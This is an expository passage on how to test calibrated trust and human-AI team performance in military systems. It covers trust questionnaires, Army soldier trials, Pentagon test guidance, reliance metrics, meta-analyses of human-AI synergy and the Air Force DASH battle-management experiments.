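Questionnaires are cheap, and soldiers can complete one between missions. One of the best known is the scale that Jian, Bisantz and colleagues published in 2000. It has twelve statements about a system, which people rate from 1 to 7. Seven express trust, such as "The system is dependable", and five express distrust, such as "I am wary of the system". Jian and colleagues collected words that people associate with trust and distrust, grouped them using people's ratings, and wrote the statements from those groups.

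The Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST), which Wojton, Porter and colleagues published in 2020, is shorter and closer to military testing. Some of its nine statements concern how well the user understands the system ("I understand the limitations of the system"), and the rest concern how well the system performs ("The system performs the way it should"). Wojton and colleagues checked the scale on a sample of people with military ties and a sample of civilians.

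Researchers usually build and check such a scale in this order:

1. They write more statements than they need and have a large group of people rate a system with them.
2. They use factor analysis to find out which statements measure the same thing, and drop those that fit badly.
3. They calculate the scale's reliability, which is how consistently its statements agree with one another.
4. They give the scale to new people and check whether the scores predict something they ought to predict, such as whether people use the system.

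Factor analysis starts from the correlations between answers. Suppose one underlying attitude, or factor, explains the answers to two statements. Each statement has a loading, which in this simple case is its correlation with the factor. If the loadings are 0.8 and 0.7, the two statements should correlate at about 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If their actual correlation is only 0.1, one factor cannot explain the answers to both. The analyst looks for a small number of factors that together reproduce the table of correlations, then reads the statements that load on each factor and uses judgement to choose a name for it, such as "trust".

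The usual measure of reliability is Cronbach's alpha. If all the statements vary equally, it depends only on their number k and their average correlation r:

α = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

If statements have an average correlation of 0.4 with each other, three of them give an alpha of 0.67 and twelve give 0.89. Researchers commonly want at least 0.7, so a long questionnaire can reach that threshold even if its statements are only moderately related. But a high alpha is not evidence of construct validity, so the fourth step matters most.

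Mezzacappa and colleagues object that the data behind existing trust scales come mainly from civilians or from young military personnel with little experience of soldiers' operations, and that general statements miss what is particular to trusting a weapon in battle. For example, one of Jian's distrust statements is that the system's actions will have a harmful or injurious outcome. Agreeing with this about a car or a medical device is a sign of distrust. A soldier who agrees that an armed drone will injure people may only be describing its purpose, but her answer still lowers the drone's trust score.

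*Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) notes that existing surveys, designed to measure trust between people or trust in automation, may miss what is specific to teams of people and autonomous machines.

### The Army's own questionnaire

For its questionnaire, the Army laboratory consulted a major and a sergeant first class with long experience of military schools. A West Point cadet on an internship put the laboratory in touch with them. Soldiers choose between an AI and a "battle buddy" for tasks that could get people killed, such as staying concealed, providing covering fire, protecting a flank, avoiding friendly fire and carrying out an order to kill without close supervision. They answer on a scale from 1 to 5, mark statements true or false, and explain their answers in a few words.

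These questions are much closer to a soldier's decisions than the question of whether a system has integrity. Comparing the machine with a human comrade also takes into account something like P_man, the chance of success without the machine, which the Jian scale leaves out. But if a soldier says she prefers her comrade for covering fire, her answer alone doesn't show whether she is right.

The laboratory ran a factor analysis on answers from three of its events and found four factors. The first covered whether the device followed the mission plan and worked properly. The second concerned negligence or danger, and the third compared the device with a soldier. Mezzacappa and colleagues call the fourth odd because its questions were positive about trust but had negative loadings. They concluded that this version of the questionnaire may not be a clear measure of trust, and they suspected that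 some questions were confusing or double-barrelled (asking about two things at once). For example, a soldier who considers a drone accurate but dangerous cannot give a clear answer to "Is it accurate and safe?"

The negative loadings alone are a weak reason for concern because a factor's direction is arbitrary. If every question on a factor loads negatively, the analyst can reverse the signs without changing anything else. The separation between working properly and being dangerous may be more informative. A soldier might think that a robot follows the plan well but is likely to shoot the wrong person. The Jian scale is usually scored by reversing the distrust answers and averaging all twelve items, which hides this combination. Someone who gives 7 to all seven trust statements and all five distrust statements scores (7 × 7 + 5 × 1) / 12 = 4.5, close to the 4.0 of someone who has no opinion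 and marks the midpoint throughout.

The sample was also small for factor analysis. The three events had 67 participants in total, and common rules of thumb for the minimum range from 100 people to several hundred. Many of the soldiers filled in the questionnaire more than once, but repeated answers from one person add less information than answers from different people. The four factors might therefore change with a new group of soldiers. Publishing the disappointing result was still useful, because another team might otherwise have adopted the questionnaire for its apparent realism.

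### Six events with soldiers

The six events went from imagined machines to live ammunition.

| Event | Soldiers | Machines | When they rated their trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop wargame | 13 | Armed drones and four-legged robots projected for 2030 and 2040 | After each scenario |
| Demonstration | 10 | Four kinds of aerial drone | After each demonstration |
| Virtual environment | 26 | Armed drone and armed four-legged robot | After using them |
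| Mock battles | 18 | Armed drone, among other systems | Before and after training, and after missions |
| Engineering exercise | 23 | Four-legged robot and AI mission planner | Before and after training, and after missions |
| Live fire | 24 | Armed drone (18 soldiers) and armed robot (6) | Before and after training, and after use |

The wargame could show what worried soldiers about such weapons, but it could not test calibration because the machines existed only on paper and had no success rate to compare with the soldiers' trust. In the demonstration, soldiers handled the drones, watched them fire and heard explanations of failures. This gave them some evidence on which to base their trust, although they had not used the drones on a mission.

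Repeated questionnaires, as in the mock battles, can show whether trust changes after training or after a mission. One platoon trained with the armed drone and then fought with it over three weeks, by day and by night. Law, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) emphasise that trust and trustworthiness change as users and systems gain a history together, so a single score soon goes out of date. To interpret a drop in trust after the platoon's missions, researchers would also need to know how the drone performed on each one, because the drop may reflect good calibration if the drone failed often.

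The virtual environment is the most promising of the six for measuring calibration. The laboratory recorded how well soldiers performed, how much they relied on the machines and how much they said they trusted them. It used the same terrain and controllers as the live exercises and included errors that operators and machines had made there. As in the earlier drone simulations, researchers can also decide when the machine fails.

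At the live-fire event, the laboratory assigned soldiers to three groups that used the drone with different levels of success. A test of calibration requires this comparison, because well-calibrated soldiers should trust the drone less in the group where it does worse. But the exercise ended when all three drones had broken. The armed robot also malfunctioned, and only four of its six soldiers adjusted its sights and completed a round of practice. If the 18 drone operators were split evenly, each group had six people. With two groups of that size, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level only if it is at least about 1.8 standard deviations. If ratings on a five-point scale had a standard deviation of one point, the groups would have to differ by nearly two points.

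The researchers also followed soldiers for a month during the mock battles, using body cameras, fixed cameras, and audio recorders on the soldiers' uniforms and packs. These recordings might show why a soldier stopped using a drone, which a rating cannot. Mezzacappa and colleagues give no trust scores from any of the six events and reported in 2025 that they were still collecting and analysing data. Their paper shows that such trials are feasible but gives no evidence yet that soldiers' trust was calibrated.

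### Why a high score does not show calibration

Suppose three squads use the same drone to drop practice rounds. It hits 90% of targets on open ground and 40% among trees. After a day of practice, the soldiers fill in a seven-point trust questionnaire and predict how often the drone will hit in each setting.

| Squad | Average trust score | Predicted hits, open ground | Predicted hits, trees | Average error |
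|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 90% | 40% | 0 points |
| B | 6.0 | 80% | 80% | 25 points |
| C | 4.0 | 90% | 40% | 0 points |

The last column is the average of |P_trust − P_auto| over the two settings. For squad B it is (10 + 40) / 2 = 25 percentage points. The questionnaire cannot distinguish squad A, which knows the drone's weakness, from squad B, which does not. It also makes squad C look worse than B, although C's predictions are perfect. Soldiers in squad C may have a stricter idea of what "dependable" means.

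*To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024), a validation study of trust questionnaires for AI, uses the term "warranted" for trust that matches a system's trustworthiness. A tester cannot establish that trust is warranted from a questionnaire score alone, even if the questionnaire measures trust perfectly. The tester also needs the system's success rate, measured under the same conditions, and it helps to ask respondents to predict that rate.

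Measuring that success rate can take more work than measuring trust. If the drone hits four targets out of ten among the trees, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 12% to 74%. Squad B's prediction of 80% would still look too high, but a squad that predicted 65% could be nearly right or far too optimistic. To narrow the interval to about ten points either side, the tester needs roughly 100 drops among the trees and as many on open ground, with drones that keep working throughout. Testing at night and testing in bad weather would each require more drops. A test of calibrated trust therefore also requires a fairly large test of the machine, which helps explain why testers are tempted to use only a questionnaire.

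### CaTE's guidance so far

CaTE has also published guidance for people who build such systems. In April 2025, Mellinger, Brooks and colleagues at the Software Engineering Institute issued a guidebook on developing and testing lethal autonomous weapon systems. It recommends ways to discuss and design for trust, trustworthiness, calibrated trust and ethics, based on practices and measures that are still emerging. *CaTE Data Curation for Trustworthy AI* (Clemens-Sewall, Cervantes and colleagues, 2025) advises developers on promoting trustworthiness while they collect and prepare data.

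Good data can raise P_auto, but soldiers cannot learn from them when the system is likely to fail. A guidebook on emerging measures is also not yet the standard that Sablon wanted industry to follow. In 2023 she expected funding through the 2024 fiscal year and hoped for more in 2025. Mezzacappa and colleagues still wrote of future funding for analysing the soldiers' data. It is unclear whether that money arrived, or how active CaTE is in 2026.

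### What the Pentagon asks of testers

Between April 2024 and September 2025, the Pentagon issued four documents relevant to testing how people and AI work together. They cover both developmental and operational testing. Developmental testing checks whether a system works and identifies what engineers need to fix. US law defines operational testing as a field test under realistic combat conditions to determine whether a weapon is effective and suitable for typical military users.

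The earliest is a framework for human-systems integration from April 2024. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) produced it along with frameworks for testing AI models, integrated systems and operational use. CDAO (2024) announced the set as a means of building trust in AI-enabled systems. Yet CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) describes human-systems testing as checking whether the AI helps people understand their surroundings, make informed decisions and carry out their missions, all of which can be assessed without measuring trust.

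CDAO wrote the frameworks for working-level testers and wanted to get those without AI expertise to "an ~80-90% solution". That range describes how much of the job the guidance should help a tester do, not the score a system needs to pass. The framework's subtitle, *What to Consider in a Test & Evaluation Strategy*, also presents it as a planning aid. The Pentagon normally sets the performance a weapon must reach in that weapon's own requirements. A tester can therefore apply a pass mark for human-machine interaction only if the requirements include one, and whoever writes them needs a measure in which to state it.

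The December 2024 manual, DoDM 5000.101, covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It carries more weight than a guidebook because the department's organisations must follow the procedures in Pentagon manuals. Operational testing is also the better stage for finding badly calibrated trust, since typical users have to complete missions with the machine. If soldiers ignore a good drone or follow a bad one, the mission results should suffer. But an operational test lasts only weeks, so it can reveal frequent mistakes more easily than it can show how users respond to a failure that occurs once a year.

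The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) helps government teams plan and carry out developmental tests. The department describes it as the test community's current consensus and expects it to need updates. This is sensible for a fast-moving technology, but consensus among testers does not show how often a test passes a dangerous system.

The Department of Defense was more direct about the gap in its September 2025 *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook*, which lists among the challenges that the department's models and measures for human-autonomy teaming "are not yet comprehensive or mature". The guidebook also warns that black-box software performs in unknown ways in untested scenarios. It recommends breaking the mission and the system into parts, testing them repeatedly and continuing to add to the evidence that the system is trustworthy.

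That assessment came ten years after the first workshop and two years after CaTE's launch. It also implies that none of the three earlier documents had solved the problem. If one had included a validated measure of calibrated trust, with a sample size and a pass mark, the department would have had a mature measure to recommend.

A single sample size would not suit every system anyway, because the number of people needed depends on the pass mark. Suppose a programme requires that at least 90% of soldiers reject a drone's bad recommendation the first time they see one. By the calculation in the first section, showing this with 95% confidence takes 29 soldiers if all of them reject it, or 46 if one accepts it. The Army can manage tests of this size, as its virtual environment alone had 26 soldiers. If the requirement were 99%, the tester would need 299 soldiers, all of whom reject it. Guidance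 could give testers this calculation and let each programme set the percentage, with a higher one for systems where a mistake could kill someone.

### Whether testers should measure trust at all

Some specialists would have testers assess a system's trustworthiness rather than users' trust in it, and there are good practical reasons to do so. A tester can count how often a drone hits its target, but a soldier's trust in the drone may also depend on rumours, the instructor's manner or a bad experience with another machine. At Fort Carson, the gunners seem to have adopted the operators' opinion of a function they did not use themselves. In the two experiments on directing drones, trust ratings had no clear relation to performance.

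Trust is also a poor target, because a programme manager who has to report high trust may find it easier to raise the score with a persuasive briefing than with a better machine. The Pentagon's aim of ensuring warfighter trust creates some pressure to take the easier route.

*Measuring AIES Trustworthiness* (Pomales, 2025) shows how to assess a system's trustworthiness without users' opinions. Program offices break the system's top-level requirements into smaller ones to guide developers, and a checklist is then used to assess how rigorous these are and how they will make the system more trustworthy. This can catch a missing requirement before the system is built, when it is easy to correct. But the method assesses what developers intend, and even a system that meets every requirement can mislead its operator about when it will fail.

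The result of using a machine depends on both how trustworthy it is and when people use it. Boeing's assessment of MCAS misjudged what pilots would do after a sensor failed. In a 2021 briefing on testing human-machine teams, the Institute for Defense Analyses argued that evaluators need to measure the team as well as the machine and the human, using quantitative, objective measures that are relevant to the mission.

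This is a reason to test more than the machine, but those who would test only the machine are still largely right about questionnaires. An objective measure of the team might be the share of bad recommendations that soldiers reject, or the number of targets they find with and without the drone. Neither requires anyone to report a feeling. Such measures make a better pass mark than a trust score, because a programme cannot improve them merely by making soldiers more enthusiastic.

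Asking soldiers for predictions is still worthwhile, because their answers can explain a poor result. Suppose two squads send the drone into the trees, where it hits 40% of its targets, and both fail the mission. One squad expected it to hit 80%. The other expected 40% but had no other way to reach the targets. The first squad needs to learn where the drone is weak. The second already knew, so it needs a better drone or another weapon rather than more training of that kind.

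## Experiments that compare a person, a machine and the two together

When a squad finds 70% of its targets with a drone, that score may come from the drone, the squad's own skill or the way the squad combines the two. To separate these, experimenters run the same task under three conditions, called arms. People work alone in the first arm, which measures P_man. The machine works alone in the second, which measures P_auto, and people work with the machine in the third, which measures the joint result. All three arms need the same cases, or equally hard ones, scored the same way.

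An experiment without a machine-alone arm can show augmentation, meaning that people do better with the machine than without it, but not whether the machine would do better still by itself. The trial of programmers with and without AI, described in a later section, is of this kind. Synergy is a stricter standard that requires the pair to beat both the person alone and the machine alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, accept augmentation as a sensible goal where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. Otherwise, they argue, people who praise human-AI teams usually mean synergy, since without it one could just use whichever of the two does better alone.

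In the joint arm, researchers also record which advice people accept and which they reject. This pattern of reliance helps explain why a pair scored well or badly.

### A hundred pieces of advice

Suppose a machine advises an operator on 100 cases and is right in 80 of them. She decides each case as follows.

| Machine's advice | She accepts it | She rejects it and ends right | She rejects it and ends wrong | Total |
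|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 72 | 0 | 8 | 80 |
| Wrong | 12 | 6 | 2 | 20 |
| Total | 84 | 6 | 10 | 100 |

She accepts 84% of the advice, close to the machine's accuracy of 80%, so her trust looks well calibrated. Yet she ends with 72 + 6 = 78 right answers, two fewer than if she had accepted everything. Two rates describe her mistakes:

- over-reliance rate = wrong advice accepted / all wrong advice = 12/20 = 60%
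- under-reliance rate = right advice rejected / all right advice = 8/80 = 10%

If the operator had ignored the content of the advice and accepted 84% of it at random, her over-reliance rate (84%) and under-reliance rate (16%) would both have been higher. So she can tell good advice from bad to some extent, but not well enough to make up for the eight right answers she rejects.

The over-reliance rate is hard to measure precisely, because it depends only on the cases where the machine is wrong. If people accept 12 of 20 wrong answers, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from 36% to 81%. A machine that is right 97% of the time would give only about three wrong answers in 100 cases. Experimenters therefore often add extra errors, although this makes people warier.

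### Too much reliance or the wrong kind

The two rates share a weakness that *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tries to correct. When a person and a machine together do worse than the machine alone, it seems that the person should have relied on the machine more. But researchers often find that most of the errors come from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that the person should have relied on it less. Guo and colleagues attribute this contradiction to a definition of reliance that doesn't separate how often a person follows the machine from whether they follow it in the right cases.

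Their measure requires her own answer to each case before she sees the advice. It counts reliance only where the two disagree, because her final answer shows nothing about reliance if she would have given it anyway:

reliance level = Pr(final answer = machine's answer | machine's answer ≠ her first answer)

Suppose the operator above first answered all 100 cases alone and got 70 right. The following breakdown is consistent with the earlier table.

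| First answers | Cases | She follows the machine | She keeps her own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | (same answer) | (same answer) |
| Only the machine right | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Only she right | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 8 | (same answer) | (same answer) |
| Both wrong, different answers | 2 | 0 | 2 |

In 68 of her 84 acceptances she had already given the machine's answer. They disagreed in 32 cases and she followed the machine in 16, so her reliance level is 50%. Guo and colleagues compare a person like her with an ideal decision-maker who sees both answers and always picks the one with the better prospects. This takes four scores:

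1. **Baseline (R₀):** always using the better of the two alone. Here that is the machine, with 80.
2. **Benchmark (R):** choosing perfectly between the two answers. This gives 60 + 20 + 10 = 90.
3. **Benchmark at her reliance level (Rₘ):** following the machine in only 16 disagreements, but the best 16. This gives 60 + 16 + 10 = 86.
4. **Her actual score (B):** 78.

The gap between benchmark and baseline, Δ = R − R₀ = 10, is the most that the pair could gain from working together. Her shortfall then splits into two parts:

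- reliance loss = (R − Rₘ)/Δ = 4/10 = 0.4
- discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B)/Δ = 8/10 = 0.8

The ideal decision-maker would follow the machine in at least 20 of the 32 disagreements, or 62.5%. By this measure the operator relies on the machine too little, even though she accepts 60% of its wrong advice. Telling her to trust it more would help a little, since always following it scores 80. But she loses twice as much by following it in the wrong cases as by following it too rarely, and she could recover that larger loss only by learning where the machine is weak.

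The benchmark of 90 is achievable only if something in each case shows whether the person or the machine is right. If nothing does, the best strategy is to follow the machine every time, and Δ is zero. Guo and colleagues handle this with two estimates. One treats every case as distinguishable, which gives an upper bound like the 90 here. The other gives a lower bound by grouping similar cases and calculating how well someone could choose between the person and the machine knowing only a case's group. They also score outcomes by payoff, so a missed tumour can count for more than a needless scan.

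Guo and colleagues applied the measure to three published experiments. In one, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The machine was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker gained almost nothing from having the participants' answers, so the experiment could hardly have found synergy. In another, Bansal and colleagues gave people law-school admission questions and a machine about as accurate as they were. The pairs did better than either the people or the machine alone, and the experimenters suspected that explanations of the machine's advice had led people to over-rely on it. Guo and colleagues found that participants followed the machine somewhat too often, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from poor discrimination, so explanations that show where the machine tends to fail would be more useful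 than ones that raise or lower trust overall.

The main practical difficulty is getting the operator's first answer. In a cockpit there is rarely time to ask for one, and asking for one may affect the later answer. Guo and colleagues outline an experiment in which 200 people each answer 20 cases alone and later answer the same 20 with advice. Having seen the cases before may help them, but they may also defend the answers they have already given. In the third experiment, Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether a defendant would be re-arrested. One group made a prediction before seeing the machine's, and the other saw the machine's prediction at once. They found no clear difference in accuracy, which is reassuring, although the reanalysis found that the achievable scores differed between the groups.

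### What the experiments show on average

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested a person alone, a machine alone and the two together, and the full set gave 370 comparisons, or effect sizes. The researchers put different tasks on one scale by using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 means the pair averages 2.3 points lower.

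| Experiments | Pair against the better of the two alone (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Person better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Machine better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The pairs did clearly better than people alone (g = 0.64). The machines therefore usually helped people, but on average the pairs did worse than the better of the person or the machine working alone. In decision tasks, people chose from a fixed set of options, while in creation tasks they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain for creation tasks is estimated from only 34 effect sizes and could be zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant.

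Results differ most according to whether the person or the machine is better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with work by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same interface, pool of participants and machine accuracy for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the machine scored 73%, people 55% and the pairs 69%. In identifying birds, the machine again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the pairs 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. A simpler explanation may also apply. When the machine is much better, there are few cases in which only the person is right, so the pair can do only slightly better than the machine but much worse, as in Lai and Tan's experiment.

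Nearly all the spread in the results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance, so the average of −0.23 is a poor prediction for any particular system. Over 95% of the systems had a person make the final decision after seeing the machine's advice. Only three experiments divided the task between the partners in advance. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the pairs, because when the person and the machine are about equally good, which one scores higher depends partly on chance, and the winner's score is then a little too high. With 50 people in the person-alone arm and a machine whose score is fixed, this would lower g by about 0.06 at most, which is too little to explain the result.

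The experiments in that analysis mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Pairs again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the person or machine did better alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure comes from only 171 effect sizes in 54 experiments, because most researchers had not tested the machine alone. Without eight outlying experiments, that effect shrinks to −0.20. Pairs did better when the person and machine divided the work, which supports the tentative evidence from the three earlier experiments.

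AI agents did the searching, selection and data extraction for this analysis. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check. An auditing agent from a different company's model family agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions made after full review. Because the analysis includes only peer-reviewed experiments, which take time to publish, the models in it are older than the ones people use now. Still, two nearly separate sets of studies have results in the same direction, so better machines have not so far been enough to produce synergy.

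Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think the way researchers run experiments makes people look worse than they are. They re-examined the 74 papers of the 2024 analysis and found that a typical participant had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback, and the human-machine pairs in those conditions tended to do better, especially if the machine also explained its advice.

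| Condition | Pair against the better of the two alone (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations and feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Explanations, no feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

This makes sense in terms of discrimination loss, because an explanation helps an operator tell good advice from bad only if she can find out which explanations accompany right answers. But none of the studies randomly assigned participants to get feedback or not, so something else about the studies with feedback could account for the difference. Berger and colleagues say that experiments that vary feedback directly are needed to settle the question.

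Even if feedback works, an experiment that provides it represents only jobs in which people soon learn whether they were right. A drone operator may see at once whether she hit the target, but a radiologist may not learn for months, if ever, whether a shadow was a tumour. Feedback on common cases can also mislead people, as faultless lane-keeping misled some of the Volvo drivers.

### The Air Force's DASH experiments

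The US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) is a series of experiments in which people and AI plan together. Software companies have about two weeks to build tools for battle managers, the officers and enlisted staff who direct aircraft and weapons in combat. In DASH 3, held in Las Vegas in September 2025, 97% of the best machine's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the plans that people made, according to the Air Force's account on DVIDS, the US military's media service. The machines also took less than a minute, while people needed about 19 minutes.

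Col. John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, qualified its result in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). He had chosen problems outside the operators' normal training, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship or investigating a strange electromagnetic signal, and put the operators under time pressure. One participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and machines received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including spreadsheets of weapon data, and the people forgot parts of it. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up all the data and translated the narrative passages into a form its software could process, but nobody did the equivalent for the human planners.

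The design also favours the machines in a way that Ohlund didn't mention. Seven teams built tools, and the Air Force reported the best tool's score alongside the typical score for people. Suppose all seven tools were equally good, each produced 30 plans, and each plan had an 80% chance of being viable. The best of the seven would score about 90% on average through luck alone. Such luck can't explain a gap of 49 points, so the best machine probably did plan better than these people on these problems. But 97% may overstate how well it would do next time, and the published accounts don't say how many plans the percentages are based on.

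The choice of judges also matters, because whether a plan is "tactically valid" is partly a matter of opinion. The Air Force evaluated the plans itself, and neither account names the judges, describes their criteria or states whether they knew which plans came from machines. A stronger test would put all the plans in the same format, hide their origin and have two experienced planners from outside the programme mark each one separately. Their rate of disagreement would show how much confidence to place in the marks.

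The comparison's main limitation is that it has only two arms, people and machines. The Air Force reported no score for plans that the two produced together, even though it intends to keep people as the final decision-makers. Operators did work with the tools during DASH 3, and one lieutenant described some outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a good starting point.

That score could be higher or lower than 97%. Suppose an operator reviews one machine plan for each problem and rejects half of the unworkable plans and 5% of the workable ones. When she rejects a plan, she either writes a replacement, which works 48% of the time, or takes another of the machine's plans without reviewing it.

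| Machine's plans that work | No review | She writes the replacement | She takes another machine plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 97% | 95% | 98% |
| 70% | 70% | 75% | 79% |

If the reviewer writes the replacement plans herself, she improves the results of a mediocre tool but makes those of an excellent one slightly worse. This matches the meta-analyses, in which pairs tended to do badly when the machine was much better than the person. Using another machine plan as the replacement works better in both rows, but only if the machine's errors are independent. If a tool ignores the weather, all its plans for a cloudy day may have the same flaw.

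That example resembles what happened in DASH 2 in the summer of 2025, when the tools matched weapons to targets. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude told The War Zone, in *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, that a tool might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he called the errors subtle, which makes them hard for a reviewer to catch. Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, put the software's accuracy on a par with people's. It also reported that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. One tool's recommendations were valid 70% of the time, and at that rate 90 of the 300 would be flawed. An operator who took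 a minute to check each solution would need five hours for one problem.

DASH 2 ended with a comparison of people alone and people with the tools, but the figures for quantity and accuracy describe the software's output rather than what the crews chose to do with it. The first experiment, in April 2025, comes closest to a result for people and software together. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes how battle managers first worked through a scenario with their existing tools and then faced similar ones with the new software. Their average decision time fell to a seventh of what it had been. Because the software always came second, some of the gain could be due to practice. Practice alone is unlikely to make a trained crew seven times faster, but it could hide or create a modest change in accuracy. Having half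 the crews start with the software would remove the problem without requiring extra resources.

In May 2026 the Air Force linked three tools from different companies into a chain that identified an object, matched it with forces and generated plans. An air battle manager said his team could now finish five or six taskings in the time one used to take, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* (2026). Ohlund said the data analysis was still under way. Chaining makes it more important to test the person and the machine together, because errors accumulate. If each of three steps is right 97% of the time and errors are independent, the chain is right 91% of the time. At 90% per step, that falls to 73%. A person who checks only the final plan may not see that the first tool misidentified the object.

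Another DASH experiment followed in July 2026, with crews from both the Air Force and the Space Force. Researchers collected data on the operators' workload, according to ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*. Lower workload would be a benefit even if the plans were no better, but operators may also feel less burdened because they have stopped checking the plans.

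### A standing test for every new model

In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, joined with the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to ask companies for a system that would make such comparisons routine. The defence journalist Michael Peck reported that they wanted a "harness", a common test rig that evaluators could connect to any developer's AI. Experts would use it to assess workload, usability and mission performance with people only, AI only and both together. The harness would also simulate stress and failing networks, attack the AI with hostile prompts and establish what counts as a good score.

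Under the request, evaluators should find out whether the team achieves more than either people or AI alone, which is an explicit statement of the synergy standard. The request also calls for a joint score and a definition of a good score, both of which the DASH reports lacked.

However, a harness can't fully automate all three arms. The machine-alone arm can run overnight whenever a new model appears, and the results for people alone stay usable as long as the tasks and the kind of operator remain the same. But the joint arm has to be rerun with people for every model. Suppose joint scores vary between operators with a standard deviation of 8 points, and the machine's own score is known. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point advantage for the pair over the machine alone, at the usual 5% significance level, evaluators would need about 22 operators. For a 2-point advantage they would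 need about 130. Testing 22 operators is feasible for a major update, but testing 130 qualified operators every few weeks is hard. Evaluators will be tempted to rerun only the machine-alone arm and assume that the earlier joint results still hold.

### Testing the arrangement as well as the machine

The reviewer in the DASH example did better or worse depending only on what she did after rejecting a plan. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, propose testing different arrangements between a person and an AI. They call each arrangement an architecture and define it by how the person and the AI divide the work and relate to each other. For instance, the AI may propose one plan for approval or offer several to choose from. It may act unless the person vetoes the action, or take over only when it disagrees with the person. A rule that a person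 must have authority over the use of force allows many of these architectures, and Singh and Szajnfarber argue that testers should compare them under the expected conditions of use.

They built a simulation to show why, in which a ground vehicle has to cross a network of roads that may be mined. A drone scans the road ahead, a person or an AI classifies it as clear or not clear, and one of them chooses the next road. The cycle repeats until the vehicle arrives. The AI is faster than the person, but its accuracy varies greatly with the terrain, while the person's is steadier. The researchers ran several architectures alongside person-only and AI-only baselines. They varied the size of the map, the terrain, the density of mines and the confidence of the person and the AI, and they recorded travel time, classification errors and mines hit.

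The combined systems' performance did not simply fall between the two baselines. Changing the architecture changed the results even though the AI's technical performance stayed the same. The best architecture also depended on the setting, and moving to a larger map with the same density of mines greatly changed the relative performance of some architectures. If this holds for real teams, a single three-arm experiment is a weak basis for approving a system, because it tests only one architecture in one setting.

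All the evidence so far comes from modelled people. In one architecture, a person must approve the AI's classifications. Each correct decision slightly lowers the confidence she demands, and each mine strike raises it by 20%. In another, a variable called paranoia rises with every road classified as clear and resets when a mine turns up. These rules are plausible, but the results follow from them, and real operators may lose trust faster or recover it more slowly. The reported statistical significance adds little, because almost any difference in a simulation becomes significant after enough runs. For now, the simulation is most useful for choosing two or three architectures to test in an expensive trial with people, and the settings to include.

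### Whether results carry over to other operators

Researchers often recruit whoever is available. Many of the experiments in the meta-analyses used students or crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay. Few of the participants in Hartzler and colleagues' drone simulation were the system's intended users.

The two meta-analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues give different impressions of how much the type of participant matters. The 2024 analysis found no significant effect, while the 2026 analysis found that crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did. Neither finding is firm, because a non-significant difference among such varied experiments doesn't show that the groups are alike, and the later result may arise because crowdworkers do different tasks. The 2026 analysis presents that result as a hypothesis to test.

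The effect of relative skill is better supported, and it gives a reason to doubt that a result from one group of operators will hold for another. In Cabrera and colleagues' experiments, the machine was equally accurate at two tasks, but people's own skill at them was very different. The person and machine together did worse than the machine alone at one task and better than either alone at the other. Moving from one group of operators to another can change skill in the same way. In the example of 100 decisions, suppose an expert and a novice each accept and reject exactly the same advice as the original operator. If the expert corrects all eight of the wrong answers she rejects, the score rises to 80. If the novice corrects only two, it falls to 74. An expert would probably also reject less of the right advice, so the real gap could be wider.

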